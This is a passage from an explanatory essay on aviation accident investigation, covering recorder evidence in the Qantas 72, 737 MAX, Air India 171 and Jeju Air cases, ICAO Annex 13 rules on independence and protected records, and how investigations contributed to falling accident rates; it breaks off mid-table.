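In the Qantas accident of 2008, a computer gave a command that looked likely to be fatal, but the aircraft landed and nobody died. Investigators could therefore interview the crew and passengers and examine the suspect equipment as well as the recorders. They still could not trace the causes all the way back.

On 7 October 2008 the A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reports that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened.

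An A330 has three units that supply its other systems with measurements of speed, height, angle of attack and motion. Two minutes before the first pitch-down, one unit began sending *spikes*, brief false values, on all its flight parameters. The ATSB had already established in its second interim report that the other two kept working correctly. The flight control computers received false angle-of-attack values and commanded the nose down. This explained the motion and the command, but it did not explain why the computers had acted on one bad unit when two good ones disagreed with it.

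The computers commanded the pitch-down because of a flaw in the algorithm they used to process angle of attack. The algorithm normally coped with false values very well, but it could not handle several spikes from the same unit 1.2 seconds apart. In more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the related A340s, this was the only known case in which the flaw had led to a pitch-down. The ATSB also examined how Airbus had developed the algorithm, and found that the safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered frequent spikes. Because engineers had written the algorithm as explicit rules, investigators could describe the flaw in a sentence, and Airbus could redesign the flawed part.

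The spikes needed a separate explanation. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably combined the value of one parameter with the label of another, as if it had sent out the altitude labelled as angle of attack. To find out why, the investigators looked at electromagnetic interference and at *single event effects*, in which a particle of radiation disturbs a chip, and tested the unit and an aircraft.

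Many people suspected a naval radio station on the nearby coast, particularly after another Qantas aircraft had trouble with the same kind of unit in the area that December. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that the ATSB also assessed this theory and thought the station's transmissions were an unlikely cause. The ATSB concluded that "a single, rare type of internal or external trigger event" had probably acted on slightly susceptible hardware. This explains very little, because a trigger of any kind would be either internal or external.

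The fault was so rare that it was hard to learn more about it. The ATSB knew of three occurrences in over 128 million hours of operation, or about one in 43 million hours. A single unit would have to run continuously for nearly 4,900 years to reach 43 million hours, so investigators could not expect to reproduce the fault by running one and waiting.

Airbus did not need to know the trigger to prevent another such accident, because prevention depends more on finding a cause that engineers can remove than on finding the first cause. It changed the algorithm so that the computers would no longer react to the spikes in this way, and the manufacturer improved the unit's ability to detect faulty transmissions.

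### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Ten years later, false angle-of-attack readings contributed to two much worse accidents. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

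In both crashes, the flight data showed that the angle-of-attack sensors on the two sides of the nose disagreed and that an automatic system repeatedly adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The data ruled out the possibility that the pilots had trimmed the aircraft into its dive, and they pointed to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) as the system responsible.

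The recorder data could not explain why MCAS behaved as it did, because a sensor's output and a trim command do not show the rule that connects them. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s near a stall, "an electronic fix to imitate an aerodynamic behavior" in the words of Code7700, a website for pilots. The faulty sensor was the system's only source of data, according to the summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation authority. MCAS was also "undisclosed", so the pilots were fighting a system they had not been told about.

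The Indonesian investigators also had evidence from the day before, when the aircraft had flown with the same faulty sensor. That crew had similar problems but landed. They made an incomplete entry in the defect record, and the fault was still there the next morning. The investigators learned from maintenance records how an aircraft with a known problem came to take off again, which they could not have learned from the last flight's data.

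Responsibility for the design lay in work that Boeing and the FAA did before the first MAX entered service. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that investigators criticized MCAS for relying too heavily on a single sensor. It also quotes Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, who thought the investigators' report confirmed that Boeing failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA failed to catch the problem. Investigators had to read design documents and certification files to establish this, because a flight recorder would not contain that information however many parameters it recorded.

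After Lion Air 610, a badly repaired sensor on one aircraft was a reasonable explanation, and it was partly correct. Less than five months later, an aircraft belonging to another airline on another continent crashed, and its recorder showed the same pattern. An explanation limited to Lion Air's maintenance became hard to defend, because the pattern was more likely to recur if the design was at fault than if one airline had made a poor repair.

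Boeing's changes to MCAS also suggest what had been wrong with it. In its statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing announced that MCAS would now turn on only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than the pilots could counter with the control column. The original MCAS relied on one sensor, whereas the Qantas computers had compared three sources and failed because of a gap in their filtering. The two faults look much alike in recorder data, with a wrong angle of attack followed by a nose-down command, and only the design documents show how different they were.

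### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787-8 bound for London Gatwick crashed 35 seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage*, the engines' fuel control switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" within seconds of take-off, and both engines lost their fuel. The AAIB did not say why the switches had moved.

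On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other answered that he had not. The preliminary report did not say which pilot asked the question. The exchange does not rule out much, though many readers thought it settled the matter. A pilot who had not touched the switches would deny having done so, and so might one who had moved them deliberately or without realising it.

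At least four explanations would put "cutoff" on a recorder:

- A pilot moved the switches on purpose.
- A pilot moved them by mistake.
- The switches slipped because the mechanism that locks them in place had failed.
- An electrical fault produced a false signal, without any switch moving.

These explanations have different consequences for pilots, Boeing and other airlines that fly the 787. To tell them apart, the AAIB has had to look beyond the recorders. In July 2026 the Indian government announced that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). This counts against the switches having slipped, but doesn't show whether a pilot moved them. Investigators were then still examining the thrust control module. The AAIB has also prepared a transcript of the voice recording and carried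 out a *psychological autopsy*, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. Such evidence may help, but it is far more open to interpretation than a switch position.

On 30 November 2026 the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the AAIB to review the aircraft's entire technical history, including what it described as a serious electrical failure and fire on 9 January 2022. According to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, the federation also asked whether, before the aircraft returned to service, anyone had conclusively identified the fault that damaged a power distribution panel. The federation does not claim that the 2022 incident caused the crash. Linking the two would require evidence that such a fault could affect both fuel switches, or their signals, at nearly the same moment.

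The final report on the Air India crash is late. Just before the first anniversary, Ryan (2026) wrote in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* that engine analysis was still under way. In July the AAIB expected to have a draft around October and then send it to the participating countries for comment. On 18 November the government's lawyer told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was almost finished. At the start of December 2026 there was still no final report or date for one, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022*.

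A cockpit image recorder might have shown whether there was a hand on the switches, which would have distinguished a pilot's action from a technical fault far better than another hundred parameters. It might still not have shown whether an action was deliberate or a mistake. The American advisory committee nevertheless opposed requiring image recorders on airliners.

### Jeju Air 2216 and recordings that stop

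All of these investigations eventually had recordings that ran up to or through the events that mattered, but investigators of South Korea's worst air accident in decades have no flight data or cockpit sound from the final minutes. On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed at Muan without its landing gear extended, slid off the runway and hit a concrete structure that supported a set of antennas, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The Associated Press' *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026) reports that both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash.

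Мой ГОРОД's *Пассажирский самолет столкнулся с птицами при посадке*, a timeline on a Kazakh news site, gives exact times, though it is not an official source:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:58:11 | The pilots discuss a flock of birds below them |
| 8:58:45 | After hitting birds, they shut down the left engine |
| 8:58:50 | Both recordings end |
| 8:58:56 | The crew sends a distress call |
| about 9:02 | The aircraft touches down without landing gear |
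| 9:02:57 | It hits the concrete structure |

The recordings ended five seconds after the pilots shut down one engine, while the other was running badly and giving off flames and black smoke. An aircraft's main generators run off its engines, so a loss of electrical power is an obvious possible cause, although the timing alone does not prove it. If so, the emergency that investigators most needed to understand also cut power to the recorders. Crash protection cannot prevent this kind of gap, since a recorder can survive the impact intact and still contain nothing about the period after it stopped recording.

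Investigators have other sources for the missing minutes. Airport cameras filmed the aircraft flying into the birds, air traffic control exchanged messages with the crew, and the engines contained feathers and blood. But a camera on the ground cannot show whether the pilots tried to lower the landing gear, or what their instruments displayed when they turned back towards the runway.

Air France 447 had some of the same trouble on a smaller scale. The disk in its unprotected quick access recorder was so badly damaged that specialists could have recovered only one second of data in every 100, and memory chips in two other computers were torn out or short-circuited. These losses hardly mattered because the protected recorders had survived. The BEA could even use the memories of surviving computers to fill in readings that the flight data recorder had never stored. This is possible only if several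 devices keep overlapping information and at least one of them continues to work.

The gap in the Muan recordings has made the findings harder to defend. In 2025 the Korean accident investigation board planned to announce that birds had hit both engines and that the pilots had then shut down the less damaged one. Bereaved families and other pilots accused the board of shifting the blame onto the dead crew, and it cancelled the announcement. As of August 2026 it had not published a formal cause. The board may well be right about the shutdown, since the recorders were still running at that point and it has both engines to examine. But without the next four minutes of recordings, nobody can check whether the crew noticed a mistake, tried to restart the engine or had a reason for the choice that the remaining evidence does not show.

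## Independence from regulators, manufacturers and courts

South Korea's accident board cancelled its announcement about the Jeju Air engines after bereaved families accused it of shifting the blame onto the dead crew. Even investigators who read every recording correctly can face that accusation if someone who would be harmed by a different finding has power over them. ICAO's rules deal with three such parties: the regulator that approved the aircraft, the company that built it, and the courts that may punish somebody. The rules separate the investigation from regulators and courts, but let the manufacturer take part under supervision because it knows the aircraft best.

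### What Annex 13 requires

These are the main rules in the thirteenth edition, ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024).

| Paragraph | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | The sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability | Standard |
| 3.2 | Each state has an investigation authority independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere | Standard |
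| 5.4.1 | The investigation stays separate from any proceedings on blame or liability | Standard |
| 5.4.3 | Investigators have unrestricted access, without delay, to all available evidence | Standard |
| 5.4.4 | Investigators and judicial authorities cooperate, so that legal proceedings do not impede the investigation | Recommended practice |
| 5.4.6 | After an accident that draws heightened public attention, the authority publishes a preliminary report within 30 days | Recommended practice |
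| 5.6 | The investigator-in-charge controls the wreckage, the recorders and all other relevant material | Standard |
| 5.12 | Voice recordings, witness statements and certain other records serve only accident investigation, unless a balancing test favours disclosure | Standard |
| 6.5 | The state publishes the final report as soon as possible, and within 12 months if it can | Standard |
| 6.8, 6.10 | The authority recommends preventive action at any stage, and states that receive a recommendation reply within 90 days | Standard |

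ICAO added several of these rules long after it adopted the annex in 1951. It gave certain investigation records privileged status in 1975 and separated investigations from proceedings on blame in 1994. The standard that every state must set up an independent authority dates only from 2016.

The annex describes two reports due within 30 days of an accident, neither of which has to explain it. Paragraph 5.4.6 recommends a public report, while Chapter 7 requires a report to the states concerned and, for aircraft above 2,250 kg, to ICAO.

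Paragraph 5.12 protects cockpit voice and image recordings and their transcripts, statements the authority takes from witnesses, medical and private information, air traffic control recordings, the investigators' analyses and the draft report. The list omits flight data recorder readings, although it includes what investigators write about them. A separate rule forbids other states that hold such readings from releasing them without the investigating state's consent.

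A court can obtain a protected record only if it is first satisfied that it cannot establish a disputed and essential fact without it. The court must then apply the *balancing test*, which weighs the benefit of disclosure against the harm to the current investigation and later ones. Factors include whether the person concerned consents, whether identifying details can be removed, and whether the record suggests gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. States must keep the audio of voice recordings from the public regardless of the test's result.

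### Who takes part

The state where an accident happens may delegate the investigation. If the aircraft crashes in international waters, the state of registry is responsible for the investigation, which is why France investigated Air France 447. The airline and Airbus were also based in France, so the BEA's independence from French industry mattered a great deal.

The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative. In the Lion Air crash, Indonesia was the state of occurrence, registry and operator, and the United States was the state of design and manufacture. An accredited representative may visit the scene, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the reading of the recorders, and join investigators' meetings on causes and recommendations.

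The manufacturer takes part in the investigation only through engineers whom it proposes and its state appoints as *advisers*. They work under the accredited representative's supervision, and only as far as the representative needs them. They must hand over all relevant information they have and may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without permission. The airline's advisers work on the same terms.

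Before publication, the investigating state sends its draft to the other states, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. It must either include the substance of their comments in the report or, if they prefer, append the comments. ICAO also recommends sending the draft to the manufacturer and the airline.

A state whose citizens died has far fewer rights in the investigation than the state that manufactured the aircraft. Its expert may visit the scene, see the facts that the investigating state has approved for release, follow the investigation's progress and receive the final report. A Boeing engineer can therefore attend a discussion of causes that is closed to the expert from the dead passengers' country. The difference follows from what each can contribute. In 1962 ICAO's assembly asked for ways to make experts from the manufacturing state available to investigators,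 citing their specialised knowledge, and a 1965 amendment set out that state's rights and obligations.

### The argument for leaving blame out

The case for this arrangement has three premises:

1. People involved in an accident speak openly only if the law limits what others can do with their words.
2. Open testimony helps investigators find causes.
3. Knowledge of causes helps to prevent further accidents.

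If all three hold, a state that uses investigators' interviews to punish people will have more crashes later as a result. ICAO gives this reasoning in the notes to its rules on protected records.

The Bayesian comparison used for recorder data also applies to the first premise. In an invented example, investigators ask a mechanic whether he tested a sensor. A mechanic who did the test says so. One who skipped it lies nine times out of ten if he fears prosecution, and three times out of ten if he does not. Under threat, the answer "I tested it" is only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely from a mechanic who did the test as from one who skipped it, so investigators learn almost nothing from it. With protection, the ratio rises to 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, and mechanics who skipped the test admit it seven times as often.

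The Air France 447 investigators relied on the candour of crews from earlier incidents, who described dismissing a stall warning. A pilot would be less willing to volunteer that if he could lose his licence for it.

Still, the premise is a prediction about behaviour, and ICAO's notes give reasons for it but no data. Its weakest point is that a witness cannot know in advance whether the protection will hold. A prosecutor may seize a recorder, or a court may apply the balancing test and order disclosure. Signs of gross negligence count in that test, so a witness hiding gross negligence has less reason than others to rely on the protection.

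ICAO's practical solution for recorders is to let a court official carry the recordings to the laboratory and keep custody of them during the reading, so the court and the investigators don't have to wait for each other. Statements are harder to handle, because giving prosecutors even a copy is enough to discourage candour. Prosecutors should instead gather their own evidence, for example by getting the maintenance log from the airline and questioning the mechanic themselves, under whatever rights the criminal law gives him. The exception for grave misconduct will make some witnesses less open with investigators, but without it a manager who had falsified safety records could use the confidentiality of his interview to protect himself, and few legislatures would accept that.

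The second premise is harder to defend when the party that knows the most is a company. The 737 simulations depended on models from Boeing, which stood to lose heavily from a finding against its rudder. The duty to hand over relevant information only partly solves this, because investigators cannot ask for a document they don't know exists.

Investigators who excluded the manufacturer would lose its models, so it is better to include the manufacturer and check its work. The NTSB did this with its own equations of motion before it rejected Boeing's case. Boeing's engineers could argue their view but could not block the findings. This is decent evidence that the system works, but the NTSB has the staff and money to repeat a manufacturer's calculations. A small country's authority may have to accept more of them without checking.

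The third premise has a gap, because safety recommendations are not binding. The recipient must report what it has done or is considering, or give its reasons for doing nothing. The FAA took more than two years to act on one NTSB request that 737s record more parameters, and nine years to act on another. States publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate, according to one industry estimate in The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*, so some investigations never lead to public recommendations.

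Giving the investigator power to issue orders would close part of this gap, but if an order later contributed to a crash, it would have to investigate its own decision. Keeping recommendations voluntary leaves the regulator accountable for how it responds to them, and it must still give its reasons within 90 days.

Victims' families can accept all three premises and still object, because they want to know who is accountable for a death, and the investigators, who have the best evidence, decline to address that. The threat of punishment can also prevent accidents by making managers more careful, a benefit missing from the argument.

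Annex 13 leaves accountability to other institutions. In South Korea, police sought indictments of seven transport ministry officials while the accident board was still investigating. Final reports are public, and ICAO only recommends that states consider limiting their use in court, for instance by admitting the facts but excluding the analysis and recommendations. That division seems reasonable. The threat of a trial can make people less candid in interviews, but it does not change wreckage or recorder readings, so protecting candour is a much stronger reason to keep interviews from a judge than to withhold physical evidence.

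The answer that families can go to court depends on a working justice system. It offers them very little where prosecutors are unwilling to act against a powerful airline or a ministry.

### Cockpit audio rebuilt from a picture

Keeping voice recordings private needs a different justification from keeping interviews private, because the microphones record a crew's words whether or not the crew wants to help. ICAO's notes mention privacy. Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the American ban on releasing the recordings to embarrassing audio from Delta Air Lines flight 1141, which crashed in 1988 after the crew failed to set the wing flaps and slats properly. Shortly before take-off, the crew had joked about flight attendants' dating habits so that the recorder would have it if they crashed. After the audio came out, Congress prohibited the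 release of cockpit recordings.

In May 2026 the NTSB discovered that it had accidentally broken this protection. It was investigating UPS flight 2976, which had lost an engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. All three crew members and 12 people on the ground died. For a public hearing, the board opened a file with thousands of pages of evidence, including a transcript of the cockpit recording. *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* (Skores, 2026) reports that the file also contained a *spectrogram*, a picture of the recorded sound. Investigators had made it to identify a high-pitched ringing that began just after the aircraft's nose lifted.

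To make a spectrogram, a program cuts a recording into short, overlapping slices and calculates how strong each frequency is in each slice. Time runs along one side of the picture and frequency along the other, and brightness or colour shows the strength. Another program can reverse the process by reading the strengths from the picture and adding up waves of those frequencies. The picture omits each wave's *phase*, the point in its cycle where it starts. But neighbouring slices must agree where they overlap, so software can search for phases that make them fit.

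Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, noticed the image and wrote online that the NTSB had probably released the cockpit audio accidentally. John McElhone, who makes electrical turbines and knew nothing about audio, used AI tools to write the code and recovered sound in about ten minutes. He kept it to himself, but other people posted their versions. Skores reports that the clip covered the last 30 seconds of the flight and included background noise, echoes and sound from the NTSB's tests on another aircraft.

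The NTSB responded by closing its public files on every investigation, thousands in all. *Docket Status*, the notice posted in their place, attributed the closure to "advances in image recognition and computational methods". The board soon restored most of the files, including the one on UPS 2976, but Spokane Public Radio reported that 41 were still under review. Investigators had not identified the ringing by then.

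The transcript was already public, but the leak revealed how the pilots had sounded as they died. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, called the posts "disgusting" and asked social media platforms to remove them. Manley, a pilot, thought the crew sounded calmer and more professional than the transcript had suggested. His point has some merit, but it hardly justifies taking the decision away from the families.

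The NTSB publishes evidence so that outsiders can check its work, but a spectrogram too blurred to yield speech might also be too blurred to identify a faint ringing. An authority can withhold clearer images and ask the public to trust its analysis, or publish them and risk exposing what the law protects. No rule in Annex 13 removes that choice. In the same month, ICAO's Accident Investigation Panel also took up guidance on how investigators should use AI (Thormodsson, 2026, *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*).

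### Where independence failed

India has an investigation authority separate from its aviation regulator, but both belong to the Ministry of Civil Aviation. Mondaq's *Institutional Independence In Aircraft Accident Investigations* examines the rules India introduced in November 2025, five months after the Air India crash. The head of the investigation authority can appoint an investigator-in-charge, and the government can order a formal investigation of its own. The article argues that the government has the real control over both decisions. It adds that an investigator so close to the regulator would struggle to scrutinise a certification process as other investigators did after the 737 MAX crashes.

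Paragraph 3.2 requires independence from bodies that *could* interfere, so sharing a ministry is hard to defend, even though it doesn't prove that anybody interfered with the Air India investigation. The arrangement has also reduced public trust in the authority. Hindustan Times' *Why AAIB’s AI-171 investigation faces a major crisis of confidence*, a sharply critical opinion piece, reports that the dead captain's father has repeatedly gone to court over what he sees as an attempt to blame his son and absolve Boeing, the airline and the regulator. The Federation of Indian Pilots accuses the authority of unlawfully disclosing protected information.

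The preliminary report's handling of the cockpit exchange about the fuel switches shows how such disputes start. Annex 13 forbids investigators to name the people involved, but this does little to protect their identities when there were only two pilots and the press knows both names. The annex allows protected material in a final report if it is needed for the analysis. The authority published this exchange in a preliminary report, before it could explain the exchange, and readers came up with their own explanations.

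On 8 January 2020, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down a Ukrainian airliner, flight PS752, with a missile. Iran led the safety investigation because the aircraft had crashed on its territory. The association of the victims' families compared this conflict of interest to letting a murderer investigate the murder.

If the responsible state fails to start an investigation, paragraph 5.1.3 lets other states ask to conduct one, and go ahead if they get no reply within 30 days. Iran did start an investigation, so Ukraine and Canada could not use this rule. Even if it had applied, it would not have guaranteed them access to the wreckage.

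Canada took the problem to the ICAO assembly in 2022, with the European Union's members and many other states as co-sponsors. In its paper, Canada argued that a state involved in shooting down an aircraft has reasons to delay the inquiry, mishandle evidence or override its own investigators. Even if the state behaves properly, others may distrust its recommendations and ignore them. Canada also cited ICAO's audits, in which accident investigation had the lowest implementation score of any area, a global average of 57% in July 2022. Two recurring problems were setting up an independent authority and keeping its work separate from judicial investigations.

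Other states have avoided the question by ending their investigations early. When an accident involves *unlawful interference*, such as an attack on an aircraft, the investigator-in-charge must inform the security authorities. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026), some states then ended the safety investigation without a final report. A criminal inquiry may identify who fired a missile without examining why airliners were still flying through the area.

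### What Amendment 20 changes

ICAO adopted Amendment 20 in March 2026 in response to cases like these, and it applies from November 2028. The proposal sent to ICAO's Council included the following changes.

| Subject | Thirteenth edition | Proposed change | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful interference | Investigators inform the security authorities | The state must also complete the safety investigation | A note |
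| Conflict of interest | A state may delegate its investigation | Guidance encourages it to delegate, or to invite observers | New Attachment G |
| Access to evidence | All "available" evidential material | All evidential material | A standard |
| Final reports sent to ICAO | Aircraft above 5,700 kg | Aircraft above 2,250 kg | A standard |
| Chapter 7 preliminary report | Due within 30 days | No longer required | Chapter 7 |

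The Council of the European Union, in its *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026), describes the amendment to Annex 13 as binding under international law. But the Annex's foreword says that notes are not part of the standards and that attachments are only supplementary material or guidance. States already have to investigate accidents, so the note on unlawful interference adds no new duty, but it does remove an excuse for stopping an investigation.

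Delegation remains voluntary. ICAO calls the central change guidance and lists measures that states "may take": delegating to another state or a regional organisation, inviting ICAO or third-party states to observe, and giving the public timely, verified facts. Under the amended annex, Iran could still lead the investigation into its own missile strike on flight PS752 and refuse every observer. Doing so would go against explicit international advice, which would make a refusal look worse and might deter a state that cares about its reputation. Families of the PS752 victims, who campaigned for six and a half years, regard the independence of safety investigations from the states involved as now part of the binding rules, but this overstates the change.

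A stronger rule would conflict with Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, which gives the inquiry to the state where the accident happened, and an annex cannot override the convention. Canada's paper stayed within that limit and left the decision to that state.

*Proposed Amendment to Annex 13* (Chakib, 2024) covers the deletion of one word, "available", from the standard on evidence. Chakib explains that an earlier amendment had inserted the word, and that a state could read it as permission to withhold sensitive material. After a shoot-down, the military could be the one deciding what is available. Deleting the word also brings the standard back into line with paragraph 5.6, which already gives the investigator-in-charge unhampered access to all relevant material. The change removes a legal argument for withholding evidence, though a determined state may withhold it anyway.

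### Remotely piloted aircraft

From November 2026, Annex 13 covers remotely piloted aircraft only if they hold an airworthiness certificate under ICAO's Annex 8 or fly under an operator authorisation in the new Part IV of Annex 6. Most hobby drones meet neither condition. States may investigate other unmanned aircraft if they expect to learn something, but the annex does not require them to.

When an aircraft has nobody on board, the rules define the start and end of a flight differently. An event can count as an accident from the moment the aircraft is ready to move for a flight until it has come to rest and its main engine has shut down. The investigator's control over evidence extends to the pilot's ground station, the data link between the station and the aircraft, and every other component in the certified design, along with the associated recordings and documents. This includes a learned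 controller if it is part of the certified design.

The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft will normally survive a crash and be available for an interview, but may also face prosecution. The argument about candour therefore matters more here than in most airline disasters. ICAO defines a remotely piloted aircraft as an unmanned aircraft piloted from a remote station. An aircraft that flies itself, with no pilot, falls outside this definition, and Annex 13 does not require any state to investigate its crash.

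## How much recorders and investigations contributed to aviation safety

Airline accidents have become much rarer, partly because of several changes that investigations prompted. Nobody has shown how much of the improvement is due to investigations. Many accidents also have no published explanation, and regulators did not use some of the warnings they had.

### The fall in accident rates

According to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), the airlines' trade body, the fatal accident rate for commercial flights fell by more than a third, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. IATA's full report shows that accidents of all kinds fell from 3.72 per million flights in 2005 to 1.32 in 2025, and *fatality risk* fell from 0.69 to 0.17. Fatality risk weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills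 half of them counts as half a crash.

The true improvement is probably larger, because IATA now counts milder damage than it did in 2005. One of its criteria for an accident is damage of more than $1 million, and it has not raised that threshold for inflation since then.

A single year's accident rate means little because chance can change it so much. In ICAO's July 2026 figures for scheduled flights, fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, and their rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. If the underlying risk had been the same in both years, 14 accidents would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident, Air India 171, killed 260 people. The rate for all accidents rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025), then fell to 2.2 in 2025.

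### Jets, simulators, warnings and training

IATA credits the long improvement in aviation safety to safety management, technology, training and a strong safety culture, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Some of these causes grew out of investigations, but others have little to do with them.

Investigators contributed least to the switch to jet engines. Airlines bought jets for their speed and lower running costs, and the engines failed less often than the piston engines they replaced. Investigators had more influence on the airframe. They traced the Comet losses of 1954 to metal fatigue in the cabin, and later designers tested for it. Over 2021–2025, jets had 0.98 accidents per million flights, while turboprops, whose engines drive propellers, had 3.70. Much of that gap probably comes from the airports and routes turboprops serve and the airlines that fly them, since both types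 have turbine engines.

Engineers also developed simulators, but many of the exercises pilots practise in them are based on accidents. In 2009 a stalled airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, and Air France 447 stalled over the Atlantic a few months later. The FAA then required airline pilots to practise recovering from a full stall in a simulator.

Engineers were working on cockpit warnings before the accidents that led to requirements for them. They had a working ground-proximity warning by the early 1970s, but the FAA made it compulsory on large airliners only after a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974. Work on collision warnings began in the 1950s. Congress required them after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and U.S. airlines had fitted them by the end of 1993.

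Investigations, and the voice recorder in particular, contributed most to crew training. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. On the recording, other crew members mentioned the fuel but did not insist. The NTSB recommended training captains to listen and their crews to speak up. United began such a course in 1981, and airlines around the world now teach it as *crew resource management*.

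These causes overlap too much to divide the credit into percentages. Suppose a warning device prevents ten crashes. All ten would have happened without its inventor. Eight would have happened without the investigation that led regulators to require the device, because only a few airlines would have bought it. The inventor then deserves credit for ten crashes and the investigators for eight, although the device prevented only ten. The history supports a narrower claim, that investigations repeatedly led regulators to make every airline adopt safety measures that engineers already had or could easily have built.

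### From the USAir crash to a new rudder system

The 737 rudder case went through every stage from accident to refit.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1994 | USAir 427 crashes near Pittsburgh |
| 1996 | Tests show that a jammed valve can reverse the rudder |
| 1997 | The FAA orders airlines to fit a redesigned valve |
| March 1999 | The NTSB names a reversal as the most likely cause and recommends a rudder system with a reliable backup |
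| 2000 | An engineering panel convened by the FAA finds other ways for the system to fail, and Boeing agrees to redesign it |
| November 2002 | An FAA order takes effect, giving airlines six years to install the new system |
| November 2008 | The deadline for the refit passes |

The full repair was finished 14 years after the Pittsburgh crash and nearly 18 years after the one at Colorado Springs. The redesigned valve gave some protection in the meantime. The FAA could order these repairs without settling what had caused the crashes, because the tests had shown that the danger was real.

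Even a process this slow was worth completing because airlines would fly the 737 for decades. If they had retired it in 2000, most of this work would not have protected anyone.

### Flight data monitoring

Airlines can learn from recordings of ordinary flights as well as crashes. In *flight data monitoring*, an airline collects data from its routine flights, usually from the quick access recorder, and uses software to find moments when a value went outside a set limit. For example, a rule might flag any approach where the aircraft was still 15 knots too fast at 500 feet. Analysts discard false readings and look for patterns by airport, aircraft type or procedure. If many crews arrive too fast at one runway, the cause may be the published approach or the instructions from air traffic control, which retraining individual pilots would not fix.

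The advantage is that there are many more events to study than accidents. At the current global rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have one fatal accident about every 15 years. A fast approach that happens on one flight in 1,000 would turn up about once a day.

ICAO requires these programmes for larger airliners, while the FAA leaves them voluntary. Pilots and airlines have to trust that nobody will use data from ordinary flights to punish them, just as witnesses need protection in an accident investigation. In AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), the NTSB's acting head of aviation safety, Warren Randolph, recalls that American government and industry began pooling safety data after a run of accidents in the 1990s, and that organisations needed protection from enforcement before they would take part. Randolph's informed but unmeasured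 judgement is that information sharing deserves some of the credit for fewer fatal accidents in general aviation (mostly private flying), although that improvement is now levelling off.

The effect of flight data monitoring on crashes is hard to isolate because airlines that adopt it usually change other things too. Airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. But the audit covers far more than flight data, and well-run airlines may be more likely to seek it.

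There is better evidence that monitoring can find hazards. Some of it comes from the US Army, which had no flight data monitoring for helicopters that flew near major airports. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), Army safety staff therefore failed to notice that crews routinely flew above the permitted height on routes around Washington. Comparing recorded altitudes with the charted limits would have revealed this. One of those helicopters collided with an airliner in January 2025.

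### Investigations without a published report

Annex 13 requires states to publish their final reports, but many do not. *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026) cites IATA data showing that only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 had led to a published final report. In IATA's latest figure, states had completed investigations of 63% of the 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023. That leaves about 75 investigations unfinished, even though the most recent of these accidents happened more than two years before IATA published the figure.

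Criminal or other court proceedings are the most common cause of delay, according to Stovold and colleagues, because some states suspend the safety investigation until the proceedings end. Other causes include military secrecy, a shortage of specialists, and governments having to criticise their own agencies.

IATA's regional figures allow a rough check on whether regions that complete more investigations have fewer accidents.

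| Region | Investigations completed, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
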